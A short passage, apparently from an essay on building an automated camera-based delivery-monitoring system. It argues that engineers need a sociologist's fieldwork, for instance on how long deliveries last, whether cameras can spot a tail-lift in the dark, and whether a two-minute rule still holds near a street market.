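Good engineers might have thought of much of this themselves, but they would have been less likely to know how long deliveries last. The sociologist could not have known whether the cameras can detect a tail-lift in the dark. If the cameras can't, the team has to give that judgement back to the assistant and employ enough people to make it. When the company expands to a district with a street market, somebody has to go out and watch again, because the two-minute rule may be wrong there.
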